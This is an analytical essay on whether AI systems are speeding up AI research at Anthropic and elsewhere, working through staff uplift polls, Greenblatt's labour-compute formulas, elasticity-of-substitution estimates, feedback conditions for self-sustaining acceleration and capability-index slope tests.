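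- If the 26% that Claude leads still takes half as much human time as before, and nothing else has become faster, researchers are 1/(0.74 + 0.13), or 1.15, times as fast.
- If that 26% takes no human time at all, and people do the 64% at AL3 twice as fast, they are 1/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4, times as fast.

Both cases fit the same index. The true figure could also lie outside this range, because the index covers the work Anthropic does now, including some that people would never have done by hand. That work would add to Claude's share without having saved anyone's time.

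Earlier the same month, OpenAI reported a different kind of measure in *Research acceleration*. By its own tests, the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

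The speed-up depends heavily on how much help the agent needs. If a task would take a researcher six hours and the agent needs half an hour of their attention, the researcher can do twelve times as many of these tasks. If the agent needs five hours of explanation and correction, the speed-up is only 1.2×. Both tasks would count the same in OpenAI's success rate.

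## From faster researchers to faster research

Even if the 4× from Anthropic's March poll was exactly right, and AI made everyone on the staff four times as fast at everything, Anthropic's models would not have improved four times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and a statement in Anthropic's system card implies about 1.3 times. The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how much research depends on people's work.

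### Why research speeds up less than researchers

In a hypothetical project, a researcher spends eight days writing code and studying results, and the experiment runs for another eight. Colleagues then take four days to review the code and decide whether the idea deserves a larger test. If AI makes only the researcher four times as fast, the project takes 14 days instead of 20. If it also makes the colleagues four times as fast, the project takes 11 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as without AI. Anyone who puts a 4× uplift into a formula for the speed of research is assuming this more generous case.

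In practice, researchers start on the next idea while an experiment runs, so a faster staff has more ideas to test at once. But they all have to be tested on the same chips. With four times as many ideas, the company can test only the most promising quarter, or test all of them with a quarter of the compute each. Both options help, because choosing from a longer list gives better ideas and small tests still give some information, but neither helps as much as testing every idea with the full amount of compute.

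AI researchers tend to see compute as the main limit. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research nonprofit Forethought asked some of them to imagine a future with abundant AI labour. Most said the main constraint on progress would be the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not produce an enormous speed-up.

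### Greenblatt's formula

In the Redwood Research post on the 4× figure, Greenblatt uses two formulas to get from uplift to progress:

research multiplier = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

overall progress multiplier = 2/3 × research multiplier + 1/3

The first is a Cobb-Douglas function. Its exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that if staff worked ten times as fast and also had ten times the compute, research would go ten times as fast. If only the staff speed up, the compute term stays at 1. The formula gives the speed of research at one moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

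The second formula reflects his view that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. Faster staff speed up only the progress from algorithms.

With an uplift of 4×, research goes about 2.14 times as fast (4^0.55), and overall progress goes about 1.76 times as fast (2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3). Greenblatt rounds these to 2.15 and 1.75. For overall progress to go twice as fast, research has to go 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes an uplift of about 5.3× (2.5^(1/0.55)).

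Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour too. The choice makes a big difference:

| Exponent on labour | Research multiplier at 4× uplift | Overall multiplier at 4× uplift | Uplift that doubles research | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52× | 1.34× | 10× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.14× | 1.76× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.64× | 2.09× | 2.7× | 3.7× |

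The last two columns are easy to confuse. Anthropic's twofold threshold is about the capabilities of the models, not the speed of research. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents to calculate that an uplift of about 3.5× doubles the speed of research, and he treats this as the point where Anthropic would reach its threshold. But at that uplift, overall progress would be only about 1.67 times as fast, still some way short of the threshold.

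The split between algorithms and training runs is uncertain too. If each accounts for half of progress, a 4× uplift makes overall progress only 1.57 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace takes a 7.4× uplift. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to think that algorithms may account for less of progress than is usually estimated. Software and compute improved together, so estimates of progress from better software may include gains that were only possible with more compute. If some new algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, researchers who find them sooner will have to wait for enough chips to use them.

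How much AI really speeds up staff matters as much as the exponent. The next table applies the two formulas to four estimates of uplift from earlier sections:

| Estimate of uplift | Overall multiplier with exponent 0.3 | With 0.55 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (outside guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.24× |
| 2.5× (estimate from merged code) | 1.21× | 1.44× | 1.60× |
| 4× (March poll) | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
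| 12× (autumn poll) | 1.74× | 2.95× | 4.13× |

Neither of the two lower estimates gives a doubling with any of these exponents. The March figure gives one only with the highest exponent. The autumn figure would easily give one with the middle exponent, but it is the hardest to take literally.

These multipliers leave out growth in experiment compute, which speeds up research whether or not AI helps. Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5×, research effort would be about 5.1 times as large. AI would account for only a factor of two, so research could get much faster without a large acceleration from AI. Some of the added effort would only maintain the old pace, because new ideas would be harder to find.

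### Anthropic's much higher estimate of what a doubling needs

Anthropic's April claim that a doubling would take roughly ten times the observed uplift works out at about 40×, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3×.

Anthropic didn't publish the elasticity behind this claim, but it can be calculated if overall progress rises as a fixed power *e* of uplift. For an uplift of 40× to double overall progress, 40^*e* must equal 2, so *e* = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. An uplift of 4× then makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19). Greenblatt's two formulas give almost the same answer. With a labour exponent of about 0.25, they also double overall progress at 40×, and at 4× they make it 1.27 times as fast.

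The implied elasticity also fits Amodei's February estimate of a 15–20% speed-up. With an exponent of 0.19, the median and mean productivity gains in that month's staff survey, 2× and 2.5×, would speed up progress by 14% and 19%. Anthropic's leaders may have had a similar elasticity in mind on both occasions, although a rough remark in an interview isn't enough to confirm it.

Greenblatt is very sceptical of the claim if Anthropic's "uplift" means serial labour acceleration. He trusts his formula for increases of up to about 30×, and at 30× it makes overall progress about 4.7 times as fast. He believes that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires an uplift of about 8× to double the speed of progress, which corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.44 in his own formula. He worries that Anthropic is making decisions with an unpublished model that is less concerning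 than the public ones, and he wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it privately.

There are at least three ways to explain the gap.

One is that Anthropic was talking about poll answers. Greenblatt says the company could reasonably expect a doubling when staff report 40× in its survey, if it believes the survey mostly captures people's impressions. He guesses that a poll answer of 4× corresponded to a true uplift of 1.55×. If staff always overstated by that factor, they would report about 14× when their true uplift reached 5.3×, and more if the overstatement grows as AI improves, which seems likely.

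Anthropic may also have counted diminishing returns, which Greenblatt leaves out. In the same system card, it cites them as one reason doubling its staff's productivity would fall far short of doubling its rate of progress. Diminishing returns would make an elasticity for progress over several years lower than one for the speed of research this month, so the two would not be directly comparable.

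The third explanation is that labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks. Companies' spending gives some support for this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of research to each input equals that input's share of spending. If an extra dollar of salaries bought more progress than an extra dollar of chips, the company would hire more people and buy fewer chips until an extra dollar bought the same progress either way.

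By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one-third, Greenblatt's formulas give an overall multiplier of 1.39× at 4× uplift, and an overall multiplier of 2× requires about 16× uplift. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an exponent of about 0.67 for OpenAI. This appears to be the exponent on compute, which would leave about 0.33 for labour.

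Spending shares are some evidence that the labour exponent is below 0.55, though they show only what companies believe an input is worth, and a company that can't get enough chips may spend less on them than it would like. A lower exponent makes Anthropic's claim seem less strange, especially if half of progress comes from larger training runs. In that case, 40× doubles overall progress with a labour exponent of 0.3, which is within the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

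### Whether labour can replace compute

A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, *σ*, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ*. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations.

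Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu tested this with the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* · ln(*w*/*r*)

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this result, extra labour can make up for scarce compute quite well.

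Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which allows for the possibility that researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest AI models as those models grow. In this model, progress depends on how many experiments of nearly that size a company can run, and the price of each one has risen faster than wages. They therefore added training compute to the equation, and their estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When *σ* is zero, making researchers faster doesn't speed up research unless they can also run more experiments.

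The table shows what each value implies for a 4× uplift, using a CES function with a labour weight of 0.55, which matches Greenblatt's formula for small changes. The table also includes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which critics have used to argue that compute will hold back AI research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Where it comes from | Research multiplier at 4× uplift | Overall multiplier at 4× uplift | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
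|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | First model | 2.46× | 1.97× | 4.1× |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 2.14× | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 1.93× | 1.62× | 8.0× |
| 0 | Second model | 1× | 1× | No amount suffices |

The first three rows are fairly close together. At an uplift of 4×, switching from the manufacturing estimate to Whitfill and Wu's first result changes the overall multiplier less than raising the labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 does. At this uplift, substitution greatly affects the multiplier only if *σ* is close to zero, as in the second model.

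It is hard to know which model to believe. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed its estimate of *σ*, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

The second relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs (90% versus 10% of research and development compute).

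Whitfill and Wu held the ratio fixed, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that if the ratio did change over time, their second estimate could be badly wrong. A constant error in the ratio would not be a problem, because it would change only the constant in the equation.

Both models have other weaknesses. The headcounts include staff who do no research, some of the wages come from job advertisements, and the data cover only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI did none of the research work before 2025, so they measured the effect of hiring more people, which could differ from the effect of making the same people faster.

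Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites their paper for the possibility that experiment compute could hold back progress, and leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

### Whether companies can get around the bottleneck

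When a company speeds up the slowest stage of its research, the next slowest stage can then limit output. Suppose a company can code 100 ideas a month, test 120 and review 150. If coding becomes four times as fast, every programmer could truthfully report a 4× gain, but the company can still test only 120 ideas a month, so its output rises by 20%.

The usual reply is that companies reallocate their resources. This one could move some programmers to designing tests that need less compute. If they halved the compute per test, the company could test 240 ideas a month. Once it had also moved enough staff into reviewing, its output would be 2.4 times what it was at the start. Reallocation works in this example because the staff found a way to learn as much from less compute. If they hadn't, output could not have risen by more than 20%, however the company moved people around.

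Companies do shift resources in this way, as Anthropic did when it began using Claude to review code. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Coding agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments, a tradeoff that the formulas leave out.

Compute is harder to reassign than staff. If final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, moving that 10% to experiments would have increased the compute for experiments by only 11%. The company could also use chips that now serve paying customers, but it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

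Critics of the idea that AI could greatly speed up its own research make a more formal version of the bottleneck argument. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets it out and then argues against it. The argument is that if research follows a CES function with *σ* below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on its speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, the manufacturing estimate of *σ* puts that ceiling at about six times today's speed. Estimates from across the economy put it anywhere from about 2 to 100 times.

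Forethought thinks that a ceiling below ten is implausible for AI research. Researchers with unlimited help could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, choose better ideas and make every piece of software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no real equivalent of a smaller experiment, so figures from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on judgement and conversations with researchers, since nobody has observed a company with unlimited research labour.

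Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Someone who believes Whitfill and Wu's second model would answer that the largest models grow too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

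Forethought replies that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. If that is right, the number of these experiments can't strictly limit progress. Extra labour may have made up for the missing experiments, since staff numbers at the leading companies were growing two- to threefold a year for part of that time. That would suggest that labour can replace compute. But some of what looks like algorithmic progress may have come from more compute, so steady progress isn't conclusive evidence against such a limit.

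Economists tend to find higher values of *σ* over longer periods, and one explanation is that companies need time to invent ways of working that suit their new mix of labour and equipment. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be true of a fully automated laboratory, but in 2026 people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to test at large scale. Anthropic's staff also had little time to reorganise their work around Mythos Preview before the March poll.

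Forethought concludes that *σ* is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. A 4× uplift would make research about 2.04 times as fast if *σ* is 0.83 and 2.14 times as fast if it is 1, so the ceiling hardly matters for an uplift of this size. It would matter much more if AI made researchers hundreds or thousands of times as productive with the same chips.

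## Whether faster research would keep accelerating

Suppose that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive in March 2026 and that no later model raised the figure. By Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute, algorithmic progress would immediately become 2.14 times as fast, but the speed-up would fade because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple every year, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as without AI after one year and 1.06 times as fast after two. Anthropic would eventually return to its old pace, about eight months ahead of where it would have been without AI.

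Progress will keep accelerating only if each better model raises staff productivity further, by enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas.

### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. One way to write it is

*g* = *c* · *Q*^*λ* / *S*^*φ*

*S* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train a model of the same ability, and *g* is its growth rate. *Q* is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and experiment compute, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*φ* is the return to research. The LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes a definition of *r* as the number of times output doubles each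 time the total research input to date doubles.

AI adds a loop to this model. More efficient algorithms lead to better models, and better models add to research effort. If a 1% rise in *S* raises *Q* by *k*%, then *g* changes in proportion to *S*^(*λk* − *φ*), so growth speeds up only if

*r* × *k* > 1

The product *r* × *k* is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company never adds another researcher or chip, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration". METR (2026) explains in a July note on the work that it avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth.

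The table shows two invented companies with fixed staff and compute. For both, *λ* and *φ* are 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. With each doubling, better models multiply research effort by 1.5 at one company and by 2.5 at the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if effort rises 1.5× | Time taken if effort rises 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
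| Second | 16 months | 9.6 months |
| Third | 21 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 28 months | 6.1 months |
| Fifth | 38 months | 4.9 months |

To break even, research effort must double by the time the company's algorithms are twice as efficient. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, that requires uplift to rise 3.5-fold, so staff who are 4× as productive today would have to be 14× as productive by then.

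If the right-hand column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. This is possible because the formula assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, whereas a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before its staff can use it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time each feedback loop takes is pivotal but neglected, and that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

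A loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a lasting speedup, because real companies keep adding staff and chips. If those inputs grow steadily, the long-run pace of algorithmic progress in the model is 1/(1 − *rk*) times what it would be without the loop. A strength of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast, and a strength of 0.5 makes it twice as fast. Even the company in the table whose doublings get slower would settle at about 2.4 times its old pace if its staff and compute grew.

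### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research 1. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must increase it by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

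Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If uplift rose from 1× (no gain) to 4× over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

The 9% is probably too high, for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues think that 4× is very likely an overestimate, and they note that a gain in people's productivity raises research effort by less, because research also needs compute. The next table corrects for both, using uplift estimates and labour exponents from earlier sections. Each entry shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself.

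| Uplift gained over 16 points | Uplift counts in full | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 2.5× | 2.7 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.55× | 5.6 | 10 | 17 |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. Several of the more cautious combinations in the table give figures in that range. Naam still expects very rapid progress and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

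If the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, as Naam estimates, it would make algorithmic progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run, well short of double. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests either that the loop is stronger than Naam thinks or that part of the speed-up is temporary, like the jump in the example at the start of this section.

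The return to research may be the least certain number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5× a year, for small models, to 10× a year, for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grows 10× a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the loop sustains itself at about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. At 1.5× a year, the requirement rises to about 42%, far above 9%. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on a growth rate for which estimates still differ several-fold.

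The calculation also averages over more than a year, but future acceleration depends on how much the next model adds. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's polls suggest a similar pattern, since the uplift that staff reported doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the internal model they used in the autumn. If both answers were accurate and uplift counted in full, the loop would have sustained itself over that period as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. With a labour exponent of one-third, the limit would be 1.5 points. The polls are much too weak to settle this, but they show how the recent figure could be above 15% even though the average is 9%.

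In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt makes a related criticism of Anthropic's April system card. Anthropic had argued that even if AI had sped up the development of Mythos Preview, this would be evidence about the earlier models that did the work, not about Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models already cause a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

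Other economists are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, since the feedback condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it means AI has to raise research effort by more to sustain the acceleration.

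At the other extreme, Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the feedback condition, and a doubled pace does not show that the condition holds.

### How a strong loop could stall

A loop with a strength above 1 may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI is good at improving only some of a company's algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute, the company can train the same model with about half the compute, so overall efficiency roughly doubles. After that, progress depends on the other process. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity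 can become at most twice as fast.

They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where they take many, as in changing a model's basic design. Such a loop could raise scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks for some time while doing little for other abilities. Training data could be another limit, especially if much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data.

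Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make later models better, though this feedback loop is slower. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation, so the total feedback is stronger than they estimate. Kwa notes that if compute and uplift both keep growing exponentially, standard growth models allow research output to grow exponentially too. A slowdown in investment would weaken the revenue loop even if the models kept improving.

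METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR looked or what it ruled out.

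### Uplift as a sign of how capable models are

A large uplift can change a forecast without any feedback, because it is also evidence of what models can already do. If the true serial labour acceleration were 4×, Greenblatt's median wait for automated coding would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his median wait for AI that matches people at AI research and development would fall from five years to about 2.5. He attributed almost all of the change to learning that models are closer to these milestones than he had thought, and very little to expecting faster progress.

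By a rough calculation from Greenblatt's formulas, a 4× uplift would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast as the 1.55× uplift he guesses, cutting four years to 2.7. To get down to 1.3 years, he also has to believe that much less progress remains to be made.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on a similar model. Greenblatt describes his formulas as a simplified version of that model, with somewhat different constants. In models like these, a forecaster can use the growth of coding uplift both to set the speed of research from now on and to judge how much of a programmer's job is left to automate. Using the same survey answer for both is legitimate, but any error in the answer then affects the forecast twice.

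Uplift is reasonable evidence of a model's capability when it covers the whole job. A true 4× uplift would require AI to speed up more than three-quarters of the original job, so models would have to be useful for far more than typing code. Uplift also reflects work on real projects, including problems that benchmarks leave out. This evidence was especially valuable for Mythos Preview, which outsiders could not test when Anthropic announced the 4×.

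But an assistant can be very useful long before it can work alone. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, in which the company's models reached an 80% success rate without help only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. He compares this with an estimate, extrapolated from benchmarks, that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete coding tasks of about four hours 80% of the time. The tasks are different, as Naam acknowledges, so the sixteenfold gap doesn't measure a single quantity. Still, the comparison shows that models can do well on benchmarks and be in strong demand among researchers while often needing human help.

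Uplift can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to the model's capability, such as better tools around the model, more practice, or a company's willingness to spend thousands of dollars a day on agents for each researcher. And if the 4× was uplift on new tasks, as seems likely, it is much weaker evidence about the old job that an automated coder would have to take over. Greenblatt's conclusion follows from his premise of a 4× serial labour acceleration, but Anthropic's March poll did not establish that premise.

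### The dispute over research judgement

People at AI companies still choose most of the research problems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic discusses the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research, and that a system that can't do it will never drive progress by itself.

Anthropic answers that major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress between them is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already very good at work with a fixed goal. On Anthropic's test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

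In a more open-ended experiment, agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They did well at the part of research that Anthropic calls perspiration, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the experiment did not test whether the agents could find a problem worth solving. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

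Anthropic's most direct evidence about judgement comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. Anthropic showed each model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement between models is more informative. But the test covered decisions about how to continue an investigation, such as one into why a training run kept crashing, which is a different skill from choosing what to investigate next year.

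Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, its evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people could spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that consists of setting direction. This doesn't follow without further assumptions. Suppose that setting direction used to take 5% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If AI makes everything else 10 times as fast, researchers become 6.9 times as fast. At 100 times, they become 16.8 times as fast, and at 1,000 times, 19.6. The third tenfold improvement makes researchers only about 17% faster, so the feedback from faster research to better models weakens as the overall speedup approaches its limit of 20 times. The total gain would be enormous, but it would level off unless people also got better at setting direction, perhaps because they see results sooner.

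If most progress is incremental, automating it could also exhaust the incremental ideas faster. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against continued acceleration, since AI systems that optimise algorithms on their own may quickly reach diminishing returns. Running more agents may not prevent this. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly solve problems faster and do much less to solve harder ones, although he says the experimental data are thin. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more friction and repetition as companies add agents and compute.

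The strongest reply is that models may learn judgement, as they have learned other skills they once lacked. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He argues that much of AI research also consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

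The comparison works well for small experiments, which give a clear score within hours, but less well for the choices that senior researchers make. A company may learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing only after months of work and a very expensive training run. A model would get few chances to practise such choices, and each one would take compute away from other work. Patel's argument therefore depends on whether good judgement about small experiments carries over to large ones. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement.

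METR found that people were still directing the work in October. The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and that there were "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

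## Whether measured AI progress has sped up, and why

If AI is speeding up research, new models should be improving faster than they used to, and test results can show whether they are without asking staff how productive they feel. Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but how much of that change is due to AI is much less certain.

### How a capability index works

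No single benchmark can track progress for long. Early models score near zero on a hard one, and a few years later every new model scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. In a standard form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

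Here *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so nobody has to run every model on every benchmark.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and *a* = 0.1, a model with a capability of 120 scores 50%, and a model at 130 scores 73%. Models at 150 and 160 score 95% and 98%. A ten-point gap in capability changes the score by 23 percentage points near the benchmark's difficulty but by only 3 far above it, so easy benchmarks give very little information about the newest models.

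Anthropic built its own version of the index using about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic's index scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so that model's score is especially uncertain.

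Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, so steady exponential growth in compute and algorithms produces a straight line. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year has an effective scaleup of 9×, which would add about 14 points. A year at double the pace has a scaleup of 81×, which would add about 28 points and so double the slope of the line.

### The slope test

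Anthropic looks for a change in pace by plotting each model that was its best at the time against the date. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the points on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, it tried each of the three previous models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86× to 4.3×.

The range is wide because the result depends on a single jump. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used eight models to estimate a trend of about 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview, and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

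Suppose the earlier models all lie exactly on the trend line. With a breakpoint two months before Mythos Preview, the old trend predicts a gain of 2.3 points and the actual gain is 8.1, a ratio of about 3.6×. With a breakpoint six months before, the figures are 6.8 and 12.6, a ratio of about 1.9×. The jump above the trend is 5.8 points in both cases, but the ratio is lower in the second because the calculation spreads the jump over a longer period.

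Anthropic repeated the analysis without some groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It found an upward bend, but the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

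Epoch AI's public index gave a less dramatic result. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the trend the index had followed since early 2024. The model could have been a large step for Anthropic and still about what one would expect from the leading developer at that date.

### Anthropic's case against crediting AI

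In April, Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but argued that AI had not caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the advances it could identify said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the advances were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more detail.

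Interviews can reliably identify who had an idea, but they are a poor way to find out how much sooner AI helped that person reach it. A researcher might reach an idea three months early because Claude had written the code for her previous two projects, and still truthfully say that AI played no significant part in it. The interviews also covered advances that Anthropic could trace to particular people, so they could easily miss the combined effect of many small improvements.

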